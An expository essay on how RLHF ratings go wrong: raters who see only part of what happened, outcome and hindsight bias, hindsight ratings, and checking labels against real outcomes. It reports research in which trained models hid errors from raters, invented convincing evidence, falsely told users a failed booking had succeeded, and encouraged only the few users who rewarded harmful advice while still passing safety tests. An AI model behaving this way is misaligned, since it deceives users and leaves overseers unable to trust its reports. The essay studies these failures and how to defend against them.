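An ideal rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the model behaves would get the average value right even without seeing a particular case. Real raters don't have that knowledge, and the model's behaviour changes during training. For example, a rater may have learned from earlier replies that assistants say "since you're otherwise healthy" only when the user has described her health. If the rater sees that phrase and guesses that the user did so, the guess would be reasonable before training but wrong afterwards.

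### Why something has to give

Write $J$ for the average true value of a way of behaving, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its average apparent value, and $\bar E^{+}$ and $\bar E^{-}$ for the rater's average overestimation and underestimation of it. It follows from the definitions that

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=\bar E^{+}-\bar E^{-}$$

If the behavior that looks best is not truly the best, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

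Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a model looks better because raters overestimate it more, and *overjustification* when raters underestimate it less but it actually performs worse. Their theorem states that behaviour that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the two, compared with behaviour that is best but doesn't look it. "Deceptive" does not imply intent here, as it does in the traditional definition of deceiving.

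Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it can use up time needed for other work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets her adviser for an hour a week. She could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the time to plan. If she spends the whole hour explaining, her adviser learns more about what she did, but they have no time left to decide what she should do next.

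The theorem assumes that observations are deterministic, meaning that the same events always produce the same record. Different events may still produce identical records, for example when two users send the same message. The theorem would not cover a project that showed each rater a random page of a long log, although the incentive to look good would presumably remain.

### How suspicious should a rater be?

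Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software. After an easy first step, the agent can skip a second package or try to install it with error messages either visible or hidden. The rater sees only the log. A success looks the same whether or not the agent hid errors, and a failure with visible errors is obvious. But if the log doesn't mention the package, the agent may have skipped it or hidden a failure. The rater's suspicion is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when she sees such a log.

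Suppose that a successful installation is worth 6 points, skipping it 0, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6. If a log doesn't mention the package, the rater can't tell whether the installation was skipped or failed, so she scores the log at −6 times the probability she assigns to a hidden failure. If that probability is 50%, a hidden failure gets −3, which is better than the −5 for a visible one. A visible failure gets the better score only if she puts the probability above five sixths, or about 83%.

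The table shows the average values for a fairly trusting rater when the installation succeeds half the time, and for a very suspicious rater when it succeeds one time in ten.

| What the agent does | True value, half succeed | Apparent value, suspicion 50% | True value, one in ten succeed | Apparent value, suspicion 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, with errors visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
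| Tries, with errors hidden | 0 | 1.5 | −4.8 | −4.3 |
| Skips the package | 0 | −3.0 | 0 | −5.4 |

An agent trained on the trusting rater's scores learns to hide errors, although showing them would be better for the user. Training on the suspicious rater's scores fixes this, but the agent also learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because skipping it, which is the best choice, looks like a cover-up to her.

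In another of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can add a long report that the user would rather not read. A rater who is too suspicious of silence rewards the long report, while one who is too trusting rewards an agent that skips the installation altogether. Telling raters to be more sceptical can therefore make them less likely to reward skipped installations but more likely to reward unwanted reports.

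Lang and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with an artificial rater. The agent switched between hiding and showing errors exactly where the theory predicted, and the second example matched the theory in all but four cases. The environments were simple, with a handful of possible actions, and the artificial rater calculates expected values, which people don't do reliably. The simulations therefore confirm the mathematics but don't measure how often training real models leads to such behaviour.

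### Two outcomes that look the same

A developer who knows what raters cannot see might try to correct for it by treating each rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened, rather than what did happen, and inferring the true values from that. Lang and colleagues prove that this can fail even with unlimited ratings and a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent hid errors. Suppose that when she sees a success, she thinks there is an 80% chance that errors were visible and a 20% chance that they were hidden. Her ratings show only the weighted average of the values she gives these two outcomes, say 6. She might value both at 6, or she might value a success with visible errors at 0 and a success with hidden errors at 30, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 30 = 6. An agent trained on the second pair of values would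 always hide errors.

In general, ratings cannot distinguish the true values $G$ from other values $\tilde G$ if, for some constant $c$,

$$\sum_{s}B(s\mid o)\,\big(\tilde G(s)-G(s)\big)=c\quad\text{for every observation }o$$

provided that $\tilde G$, like $G$, is a sum of values for the successive states that the events pass through. That condition sometimes rules out every alternative. It does so in the example with the long report, where a developer who models the rater correctly can recover her values from her ratings. It doesn't help with the hidden errors. Ratings of the painkiller reply would likewise reveal only a weighted average of its value for users who take a blood thinner and users who don't.

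In four simulated tests, standard training never led to the truly best action, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs did in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings did not determine the answer. They also prove that when the ratings do determine the values, a small error about the rater's beliefs causes only a small error about the values. A project would still have to find out what its raters believe, but raters won't have a belief about every line of a log thousands of lines long.

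The other way to address the problem is to show raters more. Lang and colleagues suggest letting raters question the model about what it did, which helps only if its answers are reliable, or paying for raters to inspect some cases fully and the rest partially. Developers can also train on hindsight ratings.

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this problem with human raters. Models answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for their choice. They also wrote programs to solve algorithmic puzzles. The researchers had a reliable way to check both tasks. They compared the models' answers with those of readers who had no time limit, and ran an average of 34 tests on each program.

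The researchers used RLHF to train small models with about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried one reward model based on human judgments of similar arguments and another based on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people usually check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. These judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

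| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while the share of correct outputs hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. The raters were still making an effort. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540).

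The trained models made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so raters relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. In one published case, the program written after training passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set, and the rater immediately saw that it was wrong.

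Unlike the rater in the blood thinner example, these raters had access to the deciding facts. They had the passage and could run the program, so with enough time they could have found most of the errors. But a fact that a rater has no time to look up can affect her label in much the same way as one she has no access to.

### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind these results and found problems that the original paper had not mentioned. In the reading task, the reward models scored each argument without seeing the passage, so they could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check them. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which GPT-4o judged too little to settle the question in 86% to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues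 repeated the original training, the model learned to answer with the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Because the model could hardly learn to answer correctly, it could improve its score only by being persuasive.

They then repeated the training for the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and higher reward no longer came with fewer correct answers.

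The newer model and prompts explain part of this. When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and prompts but cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. The criticism applies less to the programming results, although the training also cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

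Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, since real raters often can't check a long text either. That fairly describes many raters, but the paper had presented its set-up as standard practice, and a developer who noticed that a reward model wasn't given the passage would normally fix it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, though it is better evidence about what can happen when the judge lacks the deciding fact. The rerun suggests that supplying that fact greatly changes what the model learns.

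Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They distinguish paid raters from users, and they think the case is already clear for users.

### Training on users' approval

Micah Carroll, one of the three critics, had earlier co-led an experiment on user feedback, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The team repeatedly trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

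In one setting, a user asks an assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The user tends to give a thumbs-down if the assistant mentions the error, and over several rounds of training the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A rater who read only the conversation would see a polite confirmation and a satisfied user.

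The researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from learning to lie about whether a booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This tactic is harder for a filter to catch because a remark about the weather is often good advice.

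In another setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs, and some of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging it. An outside reader could see that the encouragement was bad, so the problem was more that users approved of the wrong thing than that facts were hidden from them. When only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. A rater who read a random sample of conversations would therefore rarely see the bad ones. The assistant also scored no differently from the original model on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

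Adding safety examples to the training data hardly changed the assistant's behaviour towards susceptible users, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve its scores on the public tests, which made it look safer.

Williams and colleagues simulated their users, partly for ethical reasons, and chose settings where they expected trouble. In some of those settings, they instructed the simulated users to reward bad replies. The results show what this training can do if such users exist, but not how many exist or how strongly their ratings would influence a commercial model. Paid raters should be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

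### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

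OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Internal tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

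Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues liked flattering replies too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data bias the reward and so change a model's behaviour. OpenAI's account of a real product is consistent with this, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. It also didn't measure how many users acted on bad advice.

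OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company said it would add one. A tester can check for sycophancy using only the text of the conversations, but would also need the airline's records to catch an assistant that falsely claims to have booked a flight.

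## Letting raters see the consequences

A traveller who arrives at the airport to find she has no booking will not give a thumbs-up to the assistant that claimed to have made one. A project can therefore ask for ratings later. People give an *immediate rating* before they know the consequences, and a *hindsight rating* after they have seen the real consequences or a simulation of them.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a training method around hindsight ratings. The name is short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main example, a shopper uses a store's chatbot:

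1. The shopper tells the chatbot what she needs and asks about the products.
2. She decides which product to buy, if any.
3. She finds out how the purchase turned out. Exposing people to real consequences can be expensive or unethical, so a language model can simulate this step.
4. She rates the chatbot.

With immediate ratings, the shopper skips the third step and has to predict how happy she will be with her purchase. The chatbot can influence that prediction. In one published case, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three available had it. Only the chatbot could see their features. After training on immediate ratings, it told her that two of them had 8K resolution, whereas after training on hindsight ratings, it told her that none did.

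### Why an imperfect simulation can help

Let $s$ be the facts about the products, $a$ the shopper's choice, and $U(s,a)$ how well that choice serves her. After the conversation she is in a state of mind $z$, and $b(s\mid z)$ is the probability she gives to each possible set of facts. In simplified form, an immediate rating reflects

$$\sum_s b(s\mid z)\,U(s,a)$$

while a hindsight rating, averaged over many simulations, reflects

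$$\sum_s P^W(s)\,U(s,a)$$

where $P^W$ is the simulator's estimate of the facts. The chatbot's words can change $z$, and so change $b$. They can't change $P^W$ if the simulator never reads the conversation. They can still influence what the shopper buys, but overselling a product no longer makes the purchase look better afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simulator is right about a television's resolution 80% of the time. The shopper gives five stars if the simulated television has 8K and one star if it doesn't. Steering her to a set that really has 8K earns the chatbot 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1, or 4.2 stars on average. Steering her to a set without 8K earns 1.8 stars on average, whatever the chatbot claims. With immediate ratings, the chatbot could earn five stars for either set by convincing her that it has 8K.

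Liang and colleagues tested this by replacing their simulator with a much smaller model, the same one they were training as the chatbot. They measured *true utility*, which is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if her purchase lacks the feature she needs. If it has the feature, the score is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. In one comparison, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.71. Training on hindsight ratings raised the average to 0.18 with the large simulator and 0.12 with the small one.

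But a chatbot can still learn bad advice from a simulator that is always wrong in the same way. If the simulator treated the painkiller as safe with every other medicine, training would reward the chatbot for recommending it to everyone. The simulator would also have to fill in the medical history of the woman with the sore knee, because she didn't mention her blood thinner. If it usually filled in the history of a healthy adult, it would make the same mistake as the raters.

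### What shoppers thought before and after

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people in the United States to test two versions of a chatbot in ten shopping scenarios. One version had learned from immediate ratings and the other from hindsight ratings. Each participant used one version, chose from a set of questions to ask it, read answers the researchers had generated in advance, and decided whether to buy.

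Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement, while the others learned nothing new. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers decided whether to keep or return their purchase. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
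|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight ratings | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Before people learned the outcome, they rated the two chatbots equally well. Afterwards, the rating of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings fell by more than a point, while the other's hardly changed. Among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings, those who gave higher immediate ratings also tended to get higher true utility. The researchers found no such correlation for the other chatbot. Immediate ratings may therefore be useful for a chatbot that doesn't mislead people, but a developer can't tell from the ratings alone whether its chatbot misleads them.

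The ratings used in training came from a language model, not from real shoppers. The model played the shopper, decided what to buy and compared the service at two stores. To check the model, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The model favored the same store as the human majority in all ten, and its shopping decisions matched people's 95% of the time. This is reassuring for shopping, although there were only ten scenarios and they came from the training data. The check provides no evidence that a model can stand in for someone recovering from anorexia or deciding whether to stop taking a medicine.

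The hidden fact was also unusually simple. A product either met the requirement or didn't, and the buyer found out at once. Advice about a career or a marriage can't be checked against a list of requirements, and people may never agree on whether it worked.

Even in the shop, learning the outcome did not always expose bad advice. In a case that Liang and colleagues present as a failure, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot knew of two, at $950 and $770, but told her that only the $950 one had them. She bought it, and it met her requirement. Her true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, but she had no reason to complain, because seeing how her own purchase turned out did not reveal that a cheaper machine would have done the same.

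The outcome must also come late enough to include the harm. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as raters see further into the future. If the rater sees $N$ steps ahead, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it (with $\gamma$ below 1), the comparison between two outcomes is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

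where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst values that one step can have. This shrinks quickly as $N$ grows, but partly because the formula assumes that later events matter less. A bleed in the third week may be worse than everything before it. If the woman with the sore knee rated the painkiller reply the next morning, she would know only that her knee felt better, and might rate it more highly than she had the night before.

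### Judging a decision by how it turned out

A shopper whose television lacks 8K usually has good reason to blame the chatbot, because it had the list of features. But the assistant that gave advice about the painkiller did not know about the blood thinner. A rater who hears about the bleed may show outcome bias by calling the reply careless for that reason alone, although she would have called the same reply sensible if the user had recovered.

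Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments on how knowing a decision's outcome affects people's judgment of the decision. In one, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. The students' ratings of the decision averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70.

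The researchers asked eight of these students whether outcomes should affect their ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the ratings from those seven still depended on the outcomes.

In another experiment, people favoured the decision-maker who won, even though they had good reason to favour the one who lost. A fellow student picked one of two decks of cards and drew a card, and both the student and the participant won $20 if it was red. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The student drew from the unknown deck first, then switched to the half-red one. Drawing a red card suggests that the unknown deck has plenty of red cards, so switching makes more sense after a loss than after a win. When the student won both draws, 13 people became more willing to let the student choose for them again, and one became less willing. When the student lost both, three became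 more willing and 12 became less willing.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery question with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The decision's average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Unlike the students, most of these people thought they should take the outcome into account, and many were therefore applying their own standard when they rated the decision lower after a failure. Only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Raters who are asked only whether a reply was "good" must decide for themselves whether to judge the reply or its result.

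Medical training does not prevent outcomes from influencing raters' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthesiologists 21 cases in which a patient was injured. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, with identical care but a temporary injury made permanent or the reverse. They divided the versions at random into two sets, and reviewers did not know the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed to permanent and rose by 28 points when it was changed to temporary.

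### Why the harm looks obvious afterwards

Knowing the outcome can also make it seem to have been more likely all along, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Outcome bias is different because it can affect a rating even when the rater knows the exact odds. Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), had people read short descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimate the probability of each of four possible endings. Some people did not learn the ending. The others read that one of the four had happened, and most of these reported endings were false.

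People who did not learn the ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. People who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%, although everyone had instructions to judge from the same passage. In all 24 such comparisons that Fischhoff made across several events, reporting an ending raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

He then told each of 80 new students an ending but asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points too high on average. Telling raters to ignore a bleed may therefore have little effect.

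Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page from a project that tracks replications, lists one success, with 890 people in 2021, and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. The successful study repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the ending.

Knowing the ending also changed which details readers thought were important. Those who learned of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp defeats. Similarly, a rater who knows about the bleed may feel that anyone asked about a painkiller should obviously ask about other medicines. She may be right, but she should be able to say so before she hears about the bleed.

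### When people compare both outcomes

Philosophers call a similar problem *moral luck*. Suppose two drivers glance at their phones on the same stretch of road, and only one hits a cyclist. Many philosophers have assumed that people blame the unlucky driver more, even though both were equally careless.

In *No luck for moral luck*, Kneer and Machery (2019) found that most of this difference disappears when people judge the two cases together. The vast majority then considered the lucky and unlucky agents equally blameworthy. Kneer and Machery attribute much of the apparent outcome bias to hindsight bias. They argue that when people do judge the unlucky agent more harshly, it is because the outcome has changed how probable they think the harm was, rather than changing their moral standard.

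That can't easily explain all of Baron and Hershey's results, because the researchers told participants the probabilities. In one experiment, a fair roulette wheel decided every gamble, and people still judged a choice to be better when it had won. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that some participants may not have believed what they read about the decision-maker's knowledge.

The two sets of findings are closer than they seem. Baron and Hershey's first 20 students also saw both versions of each case, but the researchers placed the two versions as far apart in the questionnaire as possible. The students gave equal ratings to 46.4% of the pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it. Seeing both outcomes seems to help people notice that the decision is the same.

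Raters of AI outputs would normally see one conversation with one outcome, as the anaesthesiologists did, so they would get little of that help. A project could help them by showing the painkiller reply with two endings, a bleed and an uneventful recovery, and asking whether the assistant behaved better in one. Most raters would probably see that the assistant behaved equally well in both.

### Recording the judgment before the outcome

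Hindsight ratings can correct some mistakes and introduce others because a rater asked whether a reply was "harmful" could be judging whether it injured the user, which depends on what happened to her, or whether it was reasonable given what the assistant could know at the time. The outcome is irrelevant to the second judgment if the rater has all the information the assistant had.

Baron and Hershey describe two exceptions. An outcome can be evidence of what the decision-maker knew, if the judge has no better evidence. If many users of an assistant bleed, for example, an investigator should check whether it had access to their medical records. Outcomes can also improve estimates of the risk of similar decisions in future. But neither exception justifies judging a reply differently merely because its user was unlucky.

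Since people struggle to set an outcome aside, a project should have raters judge reasonableness before they see the outcome. A commentary published by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, similarly advises against revealing a patient's outcome to people who are classifying diagnostic mistakes. It notes that radiologists read the same chest X-ray differently when they know how the patient fared.

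A form for rating the painkiller reply could have two stages. The software would lock the rater's answers to the first stage before showing her the second. The answers here are invented.

| Stage | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | Was the reply reasonable, given what the assistant could know? | Mostly, but it should have asked about other medicines. |
| Before the outcome | How likely is it to injure someone who sends this message? | About 1 in 10,000 |
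| Before the outcome | Which missing fact would most change your answer? | Whether the user takes a blood thinner |
| After the outcome | What happened to the user? | She took the painkiller for four days and had a bleed. She was on a blood thinner. |
| After the outcome | Would it have happened if the assistant had told her to ask a pharmacist? | Probably not |
| After the outcome | Did the assistant have information that you lacked in the first stage? | No |

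This record lets the rater mark a reply as both mostly reasonable and harmful. With a single box, she would have to choose, and she would probably choose "harmful" because she remembers the bleed. The separate answers can also guide different decisions. The company may owe the injured woman help whether or not the reply was reasonable. If it wants to know whether a reviewer should have caught the problem, it needs the rater's answers from before she saw the outcome.

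The last question guards against the opposite mistake, judging the assistant too leniently. The rater's first answer made this mistake if the user had listed her medicines in an earlier conversation that the assistant could read. The rater should then record a correction and the reason for it, without changing the original answer.

The participants in the shopping study also gave ratings before and after the outcome, but they rated only their satisfaction. The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 therefore combines a fair reaction to bad advice with any tendency to blame the chatbot for bad luck. Showing participants the list of product features and asking whether the chatbot had described the products accurately would have helped separate the two.

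A two-stage form does not stop the outcome of one case from influencing how a rater judges the next. A rater who has just read about a bleed may judge the next reply about painkillers more harshly, even before she learns what happened in that case. Some of this is useful learning, but one vivid injury is a poor guide to a risk of 1 in 10,000. A project can avoid the problem by having different people complete the two stages, though this requires hiring more raters.

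The choice of cases also matters. Suppose one user in 500 has a bleed after getting the painkiller reply, and a rater gives the reply six points out of seven when nothing goes wrong but two after a bleed. In a random sample, outcome bias would lower the average only from 6 to 5.992. If the project followed up only the users who complained, most of its cases might involve a bleed, and the average would be close to two. The project would then be training the assistant to avoid a reply that had worked well for 499 users out of 500, without knowing whether the alternative would have worked better for them.

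## Checking labels against measured outcomes

Few projects can follow up every user, but many could follow up a few hundred chosen at random and compare their outcomes with the raters' judgments. The rating is a *surrogate*, an early and easily obtained measure that stands in for a later outcome. Medical researchers have long used surrogates. For example, a trial of a blood-pressure treatment may measure blood pressure after two months instead of waiting years to count strokes.

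### Heart drugs that improved the surrogate

Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that suppressing these beats with drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs, the 1,498 patients had at least six extra beats an hour and had survived a heart attack within the past two years. The trial included only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs worked for everyone who entered, as judged by the surrogate measure of fewer extra beats. The researchers then randomly gave about half of the patients one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and the rest a placebo.

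Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. They did not know how the drugs killed people, but the count of extra beats had not indicated the danger.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test that rules out such surprises. According to his definition, which *Informed decision‐making* quotes, testing whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid way of testing whether it affects the true outcome. For this to hold, the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect. Write $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the surrogate and $Y$ for the outcome. In simplified form, the main requirement is

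$$P(Y\mid S,Z)=P(Y\mid S)$$

Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment someone had should not improve our prediction of the outcome. In CAST, extra heartbeats failed this test as a surrogate for death, because the drugs affected deaths in some way other than through the extra beats.

For AI labels, $Z$ is the model that wrote the reply, $S$ is the label and $Y$ is whether the user came to harm. The condition requires replies labelled "harmless" to be equally safe whichever model wrote them. An assistant that has learned to add "since you're otherwise healthy" violates this condition, because raters label more of its replies "harmless" while just as many of its users bleed.

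Hardly any surrogate meets this standard, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls very high and probably unrealistic. Researchers instead look for two things, according to Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*. Patients with better surrogate values should have better outcomes, and treatments that improve the surrogate more should improve the outcome more. A surrogate can pass the first check and fail the second, as the ratings do in O'Keefe's invented example of two messages.

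Even in medicine, the second check often gives disappointing results. Manyara and colleagues cite a review of cancer trials in which 52% of surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less between the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival, and only 23% reached 0.85. A surrogate that works for one cancer or treatment may fail for another. To run the same check on harm labels, developers would need a series of live trials, each comparing two models on their ratings and their users' outcomes.

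### Rated qualities and changed behaviour

*A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues, 2026) has both ratings and trainee responses for the same 4,210 remarks, which surgeons made during robot-assisted operations. GPT-4o proposed six qualities of good feedback and scored each remark on them from 1 to 5, using only the transcribed words. An earlier project had recorded whether the trainee then changed what they were doing and whether they acknowledged the remark aloud.

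The table gives rate ratios. A figure above 1 means that the response was more common after remarks with higher scores.

| Rated quality | Trainee changed behaviour | Trainee acknowledged the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Timeliness | 1.24 | 0.88 |
| Actionability | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| Urgency | 1.11 | 1.02 (not significant) |
| Clarity | 0.97 (not significant) | 1.13 |
| Encouragement | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Reflection | 0.72 | 1.34 |

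Trainees replied more often to clear remarks but did not change their behaviour more often. Remarks that prompted the trainee to reflect ranked best on one of these measures and worst on the other, so anyone validating these ratings would have to decide which response mattered. DeepMind similarly found that more manipulation cues did not mean more influence.

A quality with a low figure may still be useful. Surgeons often use encouragement to tell a trainee that she is already doing the right thing, so she has nothing to change. Reflection is supposed to help over months, and the study did not measure long-term learning or what happened to patients. The figures are also associations in old recordings. A surgeon may speak urgently when something is going wrong, such as bleeding, and the trainee might have reacted to it anyway.

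When two people scored 30 of the remarks, they agreed least about timeliness (a kappa of 0.44, against 0.67 to 0.79 for the other qualities). But timeliness was one of the two qualities that best predicted a change of behaviour, and a project that discarded qualities with poor agreement would have dropped it. The sample was small, and the predictions used GPT-4o's scores, but this result is a reason to check outcomes before discarding a label.

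### Correcting many labels with a few outcomes

Labels with errors can still give the right total if we know how often they are wrong. In the earlier example of a thousand painkiller cases, the best raters flag 20% as harmful, but only 16% are. They catch 75% of the harmful cases (their *sensitivity*) and clear 90.5% of the harmless ones (their *specificity*).

Let $\theta$ be the true share of harmful cases, $p$ the share that raters flag, $q_1$ their sensitivity and $q_0$ their specificity. The flags consist of the harms they catch and the harmless cases they flag by mistake:

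$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for $\theta$, which gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}=\frac{0.20+0.905-1}{0.75+0.905-1}=0.16$$

The project has to estimate the two rates from cases with known outcomes. If it followed up 200 randomly chosen users, it would expect to find 32 harmed users, 24 of whom the raters had flagged. With so few harmed users, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 87%. Because of that uncertainty alone, the corrected figure could range from about 14% to 22%.

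Researchers already use this correction where the truth is easy to establish. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers were similar. On 164 checked pairs, it correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 that were not similar. The researchers then used these rates to correct its results on a set of 65,704 pairs, assuming that it was equally accurate across that set. Painkiller replies are harder to check than these pairs because someone has to find the user, not just read the text.

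Correction cannot fix labels that barely vary with harm. The correction's denominator shrinks towards zero as the rates at which raters flag harmful and harmless cases converge, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected estimate then becomes unstable. In an extreme case from *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge of agents that handle customers' transactions flagged nothing in one batch. That result was compatible with any number of failures, so it gave no basis for a correction.

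### When the correction goes out of date

Suppose a project measures its raters' accuracy once and keeps using the figures. Among the 800 users who mention nothing unusual, the number taking a blood thinner then rises from 50 to 100, while the others are as safe as before. Harm among the 800 rises from 5% to 10%, but they write the same things they wrote before. True harm across all users is now 20%. Raters still flag 20% of cases, and the old correction still gives an estimate of 16%. The raters' sensitivity has fallen from 75% to 60%, and rereading the transcripts would not reveal the drop.

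The old correction can also overstate a rise in harm. Suppose the number of users who mention easy bruising doubles, while the harm rate in each group stays the same. The raters flag twice as many people, including many more whom the painkiller does not hurt, so their specificity falls to 78%. Under the old correction, the estimate of harm nearly triples, although true harm rises much less.

| Users | Flagged | True harm | Old correction gives |
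|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| More unmentioned blood thinners | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| More mentions of bruising | 40% | 27% | 47% |

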